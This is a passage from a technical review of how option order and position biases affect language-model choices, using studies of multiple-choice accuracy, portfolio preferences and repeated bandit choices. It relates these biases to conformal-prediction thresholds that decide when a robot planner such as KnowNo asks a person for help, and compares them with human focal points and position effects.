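Part of this could be circular, because the answer in the original order helps determine both the gap and whether the item flipped. When Ok and colleagues left that answer out of the flip count, the AUC was still 0.82 on questions with at least three options. The AUC was 0.76 among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the gap doesn't just reflect whether the model knew the answer, and close competition between options matters even when accuracy is the same. The AUC was lower, at 0.70, for telling flipping items apart from those on which the model always gave the same wrong answer. These correlations don't establish that uncertainty causes the flips.

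Khan and Logesh (2026), in *Maya a1*, found the same pattern in a model that scores all the options at once instead of generating a letter. Changing the list order changed its choice on 54% of the questions in the least confident third and 8% in the most confident third.

Accuracy limits how often a model can flip on clear instructions, because every flip involves at least one wrong answer. A planner that is 98% accurate across both orders of a two-drawer list can flip on at most 4% of the items. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four models by Tamba in which position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A low flip rate on clear instructions is therefore weak evidence about ambiguous ones. Accuracy doesn't limit flips on ambiguous instructions, but their flip rate depends heavily on how evenly matched the drawers are. Two planners'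 flip rates are comparable only if both received the same instructions in the same set of orders.

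## How strong order effects are in current models

In large recent models, moving the right answer within the list of options usually changes accuracy in English by only a few percentage points. But when two options are about equally good, as two drawers might be, their order can decide a large share of the choices. The evidence for this second result comes mostly from smaller or older models, and none of the experiments behind either result used a robot.

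### Questions with a right answer

Li and colleagues published the widest recent comparison in October 2026. They ran about 14,000 MMLU questions through eight models four times, with the correct answer always A in the first run, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. The gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across the four runs measures the combined effect of the answer's letter and its position in the list.

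The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and included GPT-5.2. In one version of the prompt, the model answered directly. In another, the words "Let's think step by step" asked it to reason first. The researchers repeated the step-by-step version in four other languages. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step | Japanese, step by step | Spanish, step by step |
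|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
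| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

In English, step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models, including DeepSeek-V4, where it fell from 8.1 to 1.5 points. It did not change GPT-5.2's gap and slightly increased DeepSeek-V3.2's. When the prompt also contained five worked examples with reasoning, most gaps shrank further, but GPT-5.2's rose to 8.1 points, the largest of any model with that prompt.

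In Li and colleagues' results, the smallest model clearly had the most position bias in English, but the relationship between size and bias was weak among the others. They nonetheless conclude that larger models have less bias. When the models answered directly, Qwen3-235B's gap was almost twice Qwen3-8B's, and DeepSeek-V4's was five times its smaller predecessor's. Averaged over all four English prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 4.4 points and Qwen3-8B's was 5.4. A tester therefore can't assume that using a large model protects a planner from order effects.

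A good result in English is also weak evidence of a good result in other languages, so a robot that takes instructions in Arabic needs to be tested in Arabic. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic compared with 2.9 in English. With only 1,425 questions for each of these languages, a gap of about a point could be chance, but gaps of 20 or 30 points could not. The language with the largest gap differed from model to model.

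Li and colleagues also claim that "thinking" models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, are nearly immune to position bias. They tested this on only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across positions. DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias to remove when it reasoned step by step, and its accuracy was lower in thinking mode. Similar accuracy across positions also doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same answer when the order changes, as Hanna and Feng's results for Llama-3.1-8B showed.

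These gaps are small compared with the first results for GPT-4, but the methods differed, so the two sets of figures don't show how much models have improved. In 2023, *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* reported gaps of 13 to 53 points on five sets of questions. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the most helpful or most harmful order for each question separately. Li and colleagues put the correct answer in the same position for every question, which produces a smaller gap in the same model.

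### Harder judgments by thinking models

Recent thinking models still change many answers when the order of the options changes and the judgment is difficult. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair described an experiment from a published paper. The other was the same proposal with a flaw that a language model had inserted, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The models had to pick the sounder design in each pair, and were shown the pair in both orders.

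A model flips on a pair of proposals when it gets the pair right in only one order. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on 47% of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 on 23%, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14% each. For Claude Opus 5, one of the two most accurate models, the reported accuracies imply a flip rate of roughly 16% to 20%. GPT-5.2 flipped on 21%, although its accuracy on English MMLU questions had depended little on position. All of these models used thinking, so Li and colleagues' finding that order had very little effect on DeepSeek models doesn't extend to every thinking model and every task.

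The experiment's design raises these flip rates. The researchers removed pairs that a group of models had already solved in both orders, which left the harder ones. They also took only one answer per order, so some flips would have happened even if the model had seen the same order twice. But when a model was right in only one order, it was often the order with the sound proposal first, which random variation can't explain.

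When models were right in only one order, they had usually not guessed the right answer. Ebadian and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 compare each explanation with a description of the inserted flaw. In 92% of the cases where Opus 4.6 was right in one order but chose the flawed design in the other, its explanation for the right answer identified the flaw and why it mattered. In one example, a model wrote that leaving certain failures out of a calculation "raises a red flag", but praised the same step when the order was reversed. A model can therefore use its reasoning to defend a choice that the order influenced.

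These questions fall between exam questions, which have a right answer, and arbitrary choices, such as which drawer to use. Based on a review by people with graduate training in machine learning, the researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. In most of the pairs they rejected, the reviewers agreed that the experiment had changed but not that it had clearly got worse. Some of the flips may therefore come from pairs in which both designs were reasonable.

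### Choices without a right answer

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. If one portfolio offers a higher return and the other a lower risk, the choice is a matter of preference. The models saw each pair in both orders and answered with only A or B.

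For seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the researchers counted how often the model chose the same position in both orders. This is the flip rate for two options. They used 180 pairs of each kind per model:

| The two portfolios | Flip rate, all seven models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| one has a higher return and a lower risk | 0% | 0% in every model |
| one has a higher return but also a higher risk | 14% | 4% to 20% |
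| equally attractive, by the model's own estimated preferences | 42% | 27% to 59% |

The rise from 0% to 42% fits the earlier finding that flips are concentrated among close options, and it shows that the pattern also holds when no option is correct. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the seven models, had the highest rate among equally attractive portfolios, at 59%, compared with 38% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

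Buchanan and Foster also offered the models two identical portfolios, so that only the letter and its position could affect the choice. Each of the five commercial models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) chose one letter in at least 96% of its answers to a typical pair. Llama-3.1-8B was much closer to even, at about 58% to 42%. Most of the open models preferred the first portfolio, but Gemma 4 preferred the second.

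The researchers note that this bias costs an investor nothing, because both letters stand for the same portfolio. But the choice between two equally good drawers for a can may still matter to a person who has one of them in mind.

The results also cast doubt on the assumption that an order effect adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. When the portfolios differed, Qwen3-14B's average order effect was 1.38, enough to make it choose the first of two equally attractive options about 80% of the time. When the portfolios were identical, it gave the less favoured letter well under 1% of the probability, which corresponds to an order effect of more than 7. An estimate from unequal options could therefore be far too low for equal ones.

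The direction of an order effect can change with the test items. Qwen3-8B favoured the first portfolio in one sample of pairs and the second in another. The size of the effect can also depend on how the prompt presents the information. When the portfolios were identical, Ministral 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, gave its less favoured letter about 4% of the probability in the original prompt and 36% when the same information appeared in a compact table. Gemma 2 changed in the opposite direction, from about 40% to 24%.

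### When reasoning strengthens the order effect

Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on four small models after telling them to explain their reasoning before choosing. Converted from log-odds, the chance that each model would choose the first of two equally attractive portfolios was:

| Model | Answering directly | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 59% | 82% |
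| Gemma 2 (9B) | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 24% |

Reasoning made the lean towards the first option much stronger in three of the models. It made Qwen3-8B switch from a lean towards the first option to a stronger lean towards the second. Reasoning may have had these effects partly by making the models more decisive in general. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, also responded almost five times as strongly to differences in return. But Gemma 2's response to return barely changed while its order effect tripled, so greater decisiveness can't fully explain the increase.

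This is the opposite of what reasoning usually did on MMLU. One likely reason is that an exam question has a correct answer for reasoning to find. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions about sets of documents on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In about two-thirds of them, thinking helped the model compare conflicting documents or identify the relevant one. If two drawers are equally suitable, more comparison won't reveal a right one, and the model may just produce reasons for the option it already favored.

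The difference could also come from the models. The four in the portfolio test are small and reasoned because the prompt told them to, while the DeepSeek models are far larger and were trained to reason in their thinking mode. Neither paper tests a large thinking model on equally good options, which would most closely match a modern robot planner choosing between drawers.

### An early choice can become a habit

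A robot may face the same choice many times, and its prompt may include a record of what it did before. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, studied repeated choices by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. In each of 100 rounds, the model chose to visit Planet X or Planet Y in search of gold, and the prompt listed the results of its previous visits. Both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, but the model wasn't told this. The researchers ran the game 200 times for each model and sampling setting.

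On the first round, the models almost always chose X. They then tended to settle on one planet. At the least random setting, at least 80% of visits went to the same planet in 90% to 97% of games. After a visit that found nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only about 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 9%.

Averages across games hide this behaviour. At one setting, DeepSeek's visits split 50/50 between the planets overall, but individual games were far from even, with some settling on X and others on Y. People in an earlier study of the same kind of task also averaged close to an even split, but individuals varied much less. Pooling a robot's choices across many households could mislead a tester in the same way.

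The instructions always named Planet X before Planet Y, so the experiment can't show whether the models started with X because of the order, the letter or both. It does suggest how an order effect could come to look like a preference for a place. If a planner first opens the top drawer because that option is listed first, and later prompts include that choice, the planner might keep choosing the top drawer after the list order changes. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but a tester can check for it by running the same items with and without the earlier choices in the prompt.

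### Why order affects the choice

One proposed cause is a learned prior over letters, meaning that the model favours some letters whatever options they label, perhaps because those letters are more common in its training text. The tests that moved or removed the letters support this explanation for some models, such as the two larger LLaMA 2 models. For the portfolio choices, Buchanan and Foster mention that they replaced A and B with randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference, although they give no figures. If so, a preference for the letter A was probably not the main cause in their experiment.

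Another explanation is that attention, the mechanism that lets a model use other parts of its input, covers only earlier text in these models. The model can use the first option when it processes the second, but not the reverse. Its internal representations of the two options are therefore based on different information, even if the options have the same wording.

One-way attention explains how order can matter, but it doesn't predict which position a model will favour. Li and colleagues found that the first position generally gave the highest accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while documents at either end of a long prompt worked better than those in the middle. A strong bias is also avoidable with one-way attention. Buchanan and Foster retrained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B with an objective that included treating both positions alike. When the portfolios were identical, the share of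 the less favoured letter rose from about 42% to more than 49%, although the models' attention still ran only backwards.

Lin and colleagues gave models lists of 80 candidates. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, both small models, chose mostly from the start of the list, even though Llama spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi gave more attention to the later candidates. This is evidence against a simpler version of the attention theory, in which a model chooses the options it attends to most.

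Their results fit better with the model favouring an early option and being less likely to switch to later ones. They identified the wrong candidate that Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, then inserted the correct answer at different points in the list. The later the correct answer appeared, the more often the model kept its original choice. In longer lists, the model had even more difficulty finding correct answers near the end. These results don't explain what produces the behaviour inside the model, and the same process may play little part in a list of two drawers.

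A related effect may occur in large thinking models. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed proposal first distorts the model's judgment of the sound one, though they say they have no clear explanation. Even when the Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5 chose correctly in both orders, they tended to reason for longer and report less confidence if the sound proposal came second. Longer reasoning alone didn't account for the lower confidence, because the models also reasoned for longer on pairs where their confidence stayed the same.

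Worked examples in the prompt are the cause with the most direct experimental support, which comes from the random-word test in *ABCD*. Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven spread of answers in their examples had a similar effect. Adding five examples without reasoning increased DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points and Qwen3-30B's from 8.6 to 19.8. In their conclusion, however, they say that an *even* spread may make the bias worse. They report no run that varied the spread, so their data can't show which spread increases the bias. Examples also can't explain the order effects in prompts that contain none, including the portfolio choices.

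## What these preferences do to a robot's actions and its requests for help

When a planner prefers a letter or a drawer for no good reason, the robot asks the person giving instructions a needless question or takes a wrong action. Which one happens depends largely on the threshold used to determine whether the robot acts or asks. A letter preference tends to lower that threshold, so the robot asks more often. A strong preference for one drawer leaves only that drawer above the threshold, so the robot opens it without asking.

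### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

To build KnowNo's labelled examples, known as the calibration set, Ren and colleagues sampled 400 scenarios at random for each experiment, each with a scene, an instruction and a goal. The planner wrote its options for every scenario, and the researchers marked the one that matched the goal. This took them about an hour and a half for tasks with a single step. Conformal prediction then takes five steps:

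1. Score each example. The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option. If the person meant the top drawer and the model gave it 0.80, the score is 0.20.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. For a target of 85% success, ε is 0.15.
3. Sort the *N* scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*N* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 examples, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so this is the 341st score. Its usual symbol is q̂.
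4. Set the threshold at 1 − q̂. With 400 examples, this is the 60th-lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option.
5. For each new task, put every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂ in the prediction set.

In the microwave example, where the threshold was 0.21, q̂ was therefore 0.79.

The method works because the score of a new task from the same source as the examples is equally likely to fall in any of 401 places among their scores. In at least 341 of these places, the score is no higher than q̂, so the set includes the correct option. The chance of this is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee needs no assumptions about the model, although a more accurate model produces smaller sets.

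The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn, but a robot has only one, which could contain unusually easy tasks. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated more strictly, to be 99% sure of reaching the target with the set they had. With 400 examples, this means aiming for about 89% and using the 44th-lowest probability instead of the 60th.

For tasks with several steps, each example's score comes from its worst step, so the correct action has to pass the threshold at every step. Ren and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that sorted three toy foods by a person's tastes. The planner succeeded in 76% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%. It asked for help in 58% of the steps and 92% of the trials, so a help rate is hard to interpret unless the tester says whether it counts steps or trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses the same worst-step scores for more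 recent robot planners.

### What the guarantee does not promise

The guarantee is that the set will contain the correct option at the chosen rate. For this to lead to successful tasks, the person must also answer the robot's questions truthfully, the text must describe the scene correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the plan. In the kitchen experiment, KnowNo's plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because its physical actions succeeded about 86% of the time.

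New tasks also have to resemble the examples, including in the order of the options. If a tester calibrates on lists that always put the correct option first and the robot later uses shuffled lists, the guarantee no longer holds.

Most importantly for place preferences, the rate is an average over all tasks. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an average is not enough for someone who wants a prediction to be valid for a particular individual, and that exact guarantees for individuals are impossible without assumptions about the data. According to *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), the success rate can differ substantially between groups even when the average is right.

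*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) distinguishes a guarantee for each input from a guarantee for each class of answer. A robot's input is the scene and the instruction, which are the same whichever drawer the person means. If 90% of people who say "the drawer" mean the top one, a robot that always opened the top drawer would satisfy an 85% guarantee for that input while failing everyone who meant the bottom drawer. A guarantee for each class of answer would protect those people, but it would need a separate threshold for each drawer.

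### Letter preferences make the robot ask more

Shuffling gives the correct option a favoured letter in some tasks and an unfavoured one in others. The model gives the correct option a lower probability when its letter is unfavoured. If this happens often enough during calibration, the threshold falls, and wrong options can then pass it too.

Suppose a planner receives only clear instructions and chooses between two options. Without a letter preference, it always gives the correct option a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. The threshold is then also 0.80, and the robot never asks for help.

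Now suppose a letter preference multiplies the odds of the option with the favoured letter by five. When the correct option has that letter, its odds rise to 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. When the wrong option has it, the correct option's odds fall to 0.8 to 1, a probability of 0.44. The correct option now has a probability of 0.44 in half of the calibration examples, so this becomes the threshold.

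In the favourable half of the tasks, only the correct option passes, and the robot acts. In the other half, the wrong option has a probability of 0.56 and the correct one 0.44, so both pass and the robot asks. The robot therefore asks for help in half of its tasks, even though every instruction is clear. It succeeds in all of its tasks if the person answers correctly. A robot that always took the most probable option would be wrong in half of them.

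A weak preference might have no effect on the help rate. If the favoured letter only doubled the odds, the correct option would get 0.89 when it had that letter and 0.67 when the wrong option had it. The threshold would fall to 0.67, and the wrong option would never reach it. A preference for a list position works the same way as a letter preference, because shuffling also moves options between positions.

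KnowNo's kitchen results fit this account. The target was 85% in all the KnowNo runs, and Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success:

| Method | Model | Planning success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | PaLM-2L | 0.87 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| KnowNo | PaLM-2L, tuned to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.86 | 0.67 |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | 2.50 | 0.86 |
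| Simple Set | PaLM-2L | 0.87 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| No help, most probable option | PaLM-2L | 0.62 | none | 0 |

With GPT-3.5, the robot had the same planning success as with PaLM-2L but needed a person's help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%. Ren and colleagues say that GPT-3.5's preference for certain letters hurt its performance and that KnowNo made up for this by having the robot ask for help more often. In the notes to their code, they attribute the model's weaker performance largely to this preference.

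It isn't clear how much of the 19-point difference comes from the preference for certain letters, because the models differ in other ways and the researchers don't report a run with the preference removed. For the same version of the model (text-davinci-003), they report a lean towards D and E in the paper but towards C and D in the code notes. They also write in the notes that the preference varied with the context, which might explain the discrepancy.

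For *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac later ran KnowNo on 200 clear and 200 ambiguous kitchen instructions. It asked for help on 67% of the clear instructions with GPT-3.5 and 36.5% with GPT-4 Turbo. On the ambiguous ones, it asked on 86.5% with GPT-3.5 and 85.5% with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5's extra questions were therefore nearly all unnecessary. A letter preference would have this effect, but so would anything else that lowered the probability of correct options.

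Average set size is a poor measure of how often a robot asks for help. Tuning PaLM-2L to follow instructions made its sets smaller, mainly by reducing the number with three or four options, but the robot asked just as often. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a clearer example from exam questions. Two methods with the same 95% coverage had average set sizes of 2.60 and 2.63, but one produced more than one option for 78% of the questions and the other for only 54%. A robot that asks whenever its set has more than one option would ask far less often with the second method. Fewer requests would be welcome when instructions are clear, but when two drawers fit, a set with one option may reflect a location preference.

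### A strong place preference makes the robot act without asking

Suppose a kitchen has a top and a bottom drawer. Given the instruction "Put the can in the drawer", the planner assigns a probability of 0.80 to the top drawer and 0.12 to the bottom drawer, whatever order they are listed in. Only the top drawer passes the threshold of 0.21, so the robot opens it without asking. If the user meant the bottom drawer, the words and the scene would be the same, so the planner would assign the same probabilities and the robot would put the can in the wrong drawer.

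If 20 of every 100 tasks are requests like this, and people mean each drawer equally often, ten tasks fail without the robot asking. A target of 85% allows 15 failures, which leaves room for five more:

| Task | Number | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| drawer request, person means the top drawer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| drawer request, person means the bottom drawer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| anything else | 80 | 75 | 5 |
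| all tasks | 100 | 85 | 15 |

The robot meets its target even though it fails every person who means the bottom drawer. The help rate for drawer requests is zero, which could make the planner look capable. An unbiased planner that gave each drawer 0.46 would have asked all 20 people which drawer they meant and, if they answered truthfully, opened the right one every time.

Calibration doesn't correct the preference, because it allows enough failures to include all the bottom-drawer tasks. In 400 examples with the same mix, the bottom drawer would be the correct option 40 times, and the model would give it a probability of 0.12 each time. The threshold is the 60th-lowest probability of a correct option, so all 40 of these examples can fall below it.

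If drawer requests made up 40 of every 100 tasks instead of 20, the calibration set would contain 80 examples with a probability of 0.12. The threshold would have to fall to 0.12 or lower, so both drawers would pass and the robot would ask everyone. When people mean two places equally often and the target is 85%, a complete preference for one place can therefore go undetected until these requests reach about 30% of all tasks. A stricter target would reveal it at a smaller share. At 95%, even the original ten failures would be too many, but the lower threshold would also lead to more needless questions about other tasks.

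The place preference can make a robot ask too little about drawers and too much about other things, such as sponges and chips. The target allows 15 failures, and the bottom-drawer tasks account for ten of them, which leaves five for the other 80 tasks. Without the preference, those 80 tasks could account for all 15 failures, so the threshold could be higher and the robot could ask about them less often. The overall help rate could go up or down, so a tester needs to measure the help rate for drawer requests separately.

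A letter preference could also make the robot open the wrong drawer without asking. If the planner gave a probability of 0.80 to whichever drawer had the favoured letter and 0.12 to the other, ten of the 20 requests would fail on average, but shuffling would divide those failures between people who meant the top drawer and those who meant the bottom one. A preference this strong would probably also lower the correct option's probability in many of the other tasks, which would lower the threshold until the robot started to ask.

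### What KnowNo's results can and cannot reveal

KnowNo's kitchen tasks could have hidden a complete preference for one location over another. Ren and colleagues drew their instructions evenly from seven types, only one of which left the location unclear. This type, which included the drawer tasks and requests such as "Put the Coke near the fruit", made up about 14 of every 100 instructions. If the planner had always chosen the same one of two places without asking, about seven of those 14 would have failed, which is less than half the failures the target allows. The planning success rate of 87% covers all seven types together, so it could be accurate even if the robot failed everyone who meant the less favoured drawer.

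The researchers did separate the types of ambiguity in a simulation, where a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. They ran each type as its own experiment, again with a target of 85%:

| What is unclear | Example | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the object's name or colour | "receptacle" for a bowl | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| the number | "a few blocks" for two or three | 2.17 | 0.79 |
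| the location | "next to the green bowl" for one particular side | 2.23 | 0.69 |

The robot rarely asked about unusual names, which often fit only one object in the scene. It asked about most of the unclear locations but acted without asking in 31% of those tasks. If each of those 31% had instructions that fitted two sides equally well, the robot would have chosen the wrong side in about half of them, or roughly 15 in every 100 location tasks, enough to reach the allowed error rate. The help rate alone can't show whether the planner favoured particular sides when it acted without asking.

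A robot can also fail after asking. In another experiment, a two-armed robot received only ambiguous instructions, such as a request to pass an object without saying which side of the table the person was on. It asked for help in 92% of tasks, and its plans were right in 84%. Since it acted without asking in only 8%, at least half of its failures must have come after a question, when the options it offered didn't include the right one. A robot can also offer options that make no sense. *Introspective Planning* gives the example of a robot that hears a request for a soda and offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple.

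Liang, Zhang and Fisac also found needless questions and overconfident actions in the same planner. They ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on 200 clear and ambiguous kitchen tasks. It asked for help on 62% of the clear ones. It acted without asking on 51 tasks, and they counted 30 of these as oversteps, meaning wrong or overconfident actions, so some of the 30 may still have matched what the person wanted. With GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo asked for help on 48% of the clear tasks and overstepped on 21 of the 56 tasks where it didn't ask. The success rate didn't reveal either problem, since it was 83% with both models, close enough to the 85% target that chance could explain the difference.

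Some planners never ask for help on more complex tasks. Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on *AmbiK*, with a target of 80%. The help rate was zero for both models, even on tasks that depended on a person's preferences, where the robot should always ask. The researchers attribute this to the models giving their first choice a much higher probability than any other option. A strong preference for a drawer would have the same effect. When the researchers reran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on its original kitchen tasks, the help rate was 85%, so a planner using this model does ask for help on some tasks.

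Overconfidence may not be the only cause of the *AmbiK* result, and a fault in the calibration is also possible. *AmbiK* reports a q̂ of 1.00 for both GPT models, which means a threshold of zero or, allowing for rounding, very slightly more. At exactly zero, every option would pass and the robot would always ask. If the threshold were slightly above zero, the robot could avoid asking only if all options but one had probabilities below it. The sets also contained only a small share of the keywords expected in a correct action, 28% for clear tasks with GPT-3.5.

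Checking success separately for each intended place would reveal a preference that these overall figures can hide. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this kind of check, beyond the overall average, as a key missing piece in practical uses of conformal prediction. In a basic version for a robot choosing between two drawers, the tester takes new labelled requests, groups them by the drawer the person meant, and counts how often that drawer was in the set and how often the robot asked. In the 100-task example, the intended drawer would be in the set for all ten top-drawer requests and none of the ten bottom-drawer requests.

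### When either option is acceptable

A preference does no harm if the person would be happy with any option that fits the instruction. For "Bring me a cola", where either a Coke or a Pepsi will do, KnowNo calibrates on whichever the model gives the higher probability. If the Coke gets 0.80 and the Pepsi 0.12, the score is 0.20, as it would be for a clear instruction. At a threshold of 0.21, the robot brings the Coke without asking, and the task succeeds.

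Under this rule, the guarantee covers only the most probable acceptable option, so the set may omit other acceptable ones. For tasks with several steps, the person's answers also have to follow the rule. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options from most to least probable, with the model's preferred option at the top, and ask the person to choose the first acceptable one.

The rule makes it important to label the examples correctly. Suppose someone marks both drawers as acceptable because both fit the words "the drawer". All 20 drawer requests in the earlier example would then get a score of 0.20, and the measured success rate would rise from 85% to 95%, although ten people would still find the can in the wrong drawer. The drawer requests would also no longer count towards the allowed failures, so recalibrating with these labels could raise the threshold and make the robot ask for help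 even less often.

The labels have to record what each person would accept, which the instruction alone can't show. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting them during a trial period in the home where the robot will work, by having the person tell the robot what they meant.

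## When a preferred place is a reasonable guess

A preference for the top drawer is an error only if it makes the robot misjudge which drawer people mean. KnowNo's kitchen tasks can't show whether it does, because Ren and colleagues picked the intended drawer at random. In a real kitchen, people who say "the drawer" might mean the top one far more or far less often than the middle one.

Suppose people who ask a robot to open the drawer, without saying which one, mean the top drawer 80% of the time. A robot that always opens the top drawer is right on 80% of requests, but its place preference score is 20 percentage points, which looks like a bias. A robot that opened the top drawer on a random 80% of requests would score zero but be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A robot that has to act without asking is right most often if it always chooses the more common meaning, even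 though this makes its preference stronger than people's own.

### Defaults that speaker and listener share

People often settle on the same choice without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he asked people to name heads or tails, and told them they would win only if their partner named the same side, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails.

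Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who could give any answer with people who were trying to match an unknown partner. When asked for a boy's name, 9% of the first group wrote John, compared with 50% of the second. The share who named the rose as a flower went from 35% to 67%, and the share who chose heads from 76% to 87%. People who wanted to match looked beyond their own favourites for the answer that the other person would also find obvious.

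The same reasoning could make "the drawer" clear enough between two people. A speaker who thought the listener needed more detail would usually add "top" or "middle", so leaving the word out is some evidence that one drawer seemed obvious to the speaker. But the speaker may have forgotten that there is more than one drawer. And in Schelling's games any answer was fine as long as the players' answers matched, whereas a person holding a can often has a particular drawer in mind.

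Focal points also depend on a shared background. Schelling's respondents came from New Haven, Connecticut, where the trains to New York run to Grand Central. Visitors from elsewhere might well have picked another landmark. Similarly, defaulting to the top drawer could work in one kitchen but fail in another where that drawer is full of knives.

### Position effects in people's own choices

People also choose by position for no good reason. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

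People favor different positions in different settings. Nicholas Christenfeld found in *Choices From Identical Options* (1995) that people tend to choose from the middle of a row when taking a product from a supermarket shelf or picking a toilet stall. Maya Bar-Hillel's review, *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays* (2015), reports that the first name on a ballot has an advantage, while restaurant dishes sell better at either end of the menu. She considers some of these effects sensible and others biases.

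A robot's position preference is not justified just because people have such preferences too. A designer who wanted to copy them would have to decide whether a set of drawers is more like a shelf or a ballot. The people in these experiments were also choosing for themselves, while a robot has to work out what somebody else means. This difference can matter a lot. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, few people wrote "John" until they were trying to match a partner's answer.

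People's preference for heads may come from word order. The New Republic's *Psychologists know how to predict coin tosses* describes research by Bar-Hillel in which about 80% of people started an imagined series of coin tosses with heads. She attributed this to the phrase "heads or tails", and her team could reverse the preference with small changes such as mentioning tails first.

An arbitrary default can help two people coordinate if both know it. The person giving an instruction never sees the order of the options in the planner's prompt, so an order effect could match what they mean only by luck. A preference for a particular place, however, might reflect common knowledge about kitchens that the person shares.

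### Whether models share human defaults

In an early study, Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) gave nine language models 2,578 pairs of questions to look for biases known from human surveys, including the effect of response order. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the models generally did not show the human pattern, and that training on human feedback made them less sensitive to changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that don't. Hasan and colleagues also tested 29 newer models on yes-or-no logic questions. Most leaned towards one answer whatever the question, but some leaned towards yes and others towards no.

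*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested focal points directly by giving more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instruction, the models had to pick any answer, guess a partner's answer or try to match a partner's answer. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1.

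When told simply to pick, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When told to guess or match, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured central options while people drew on a wider range of cues. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above, but asking for the answer most salient to humans had little effect.

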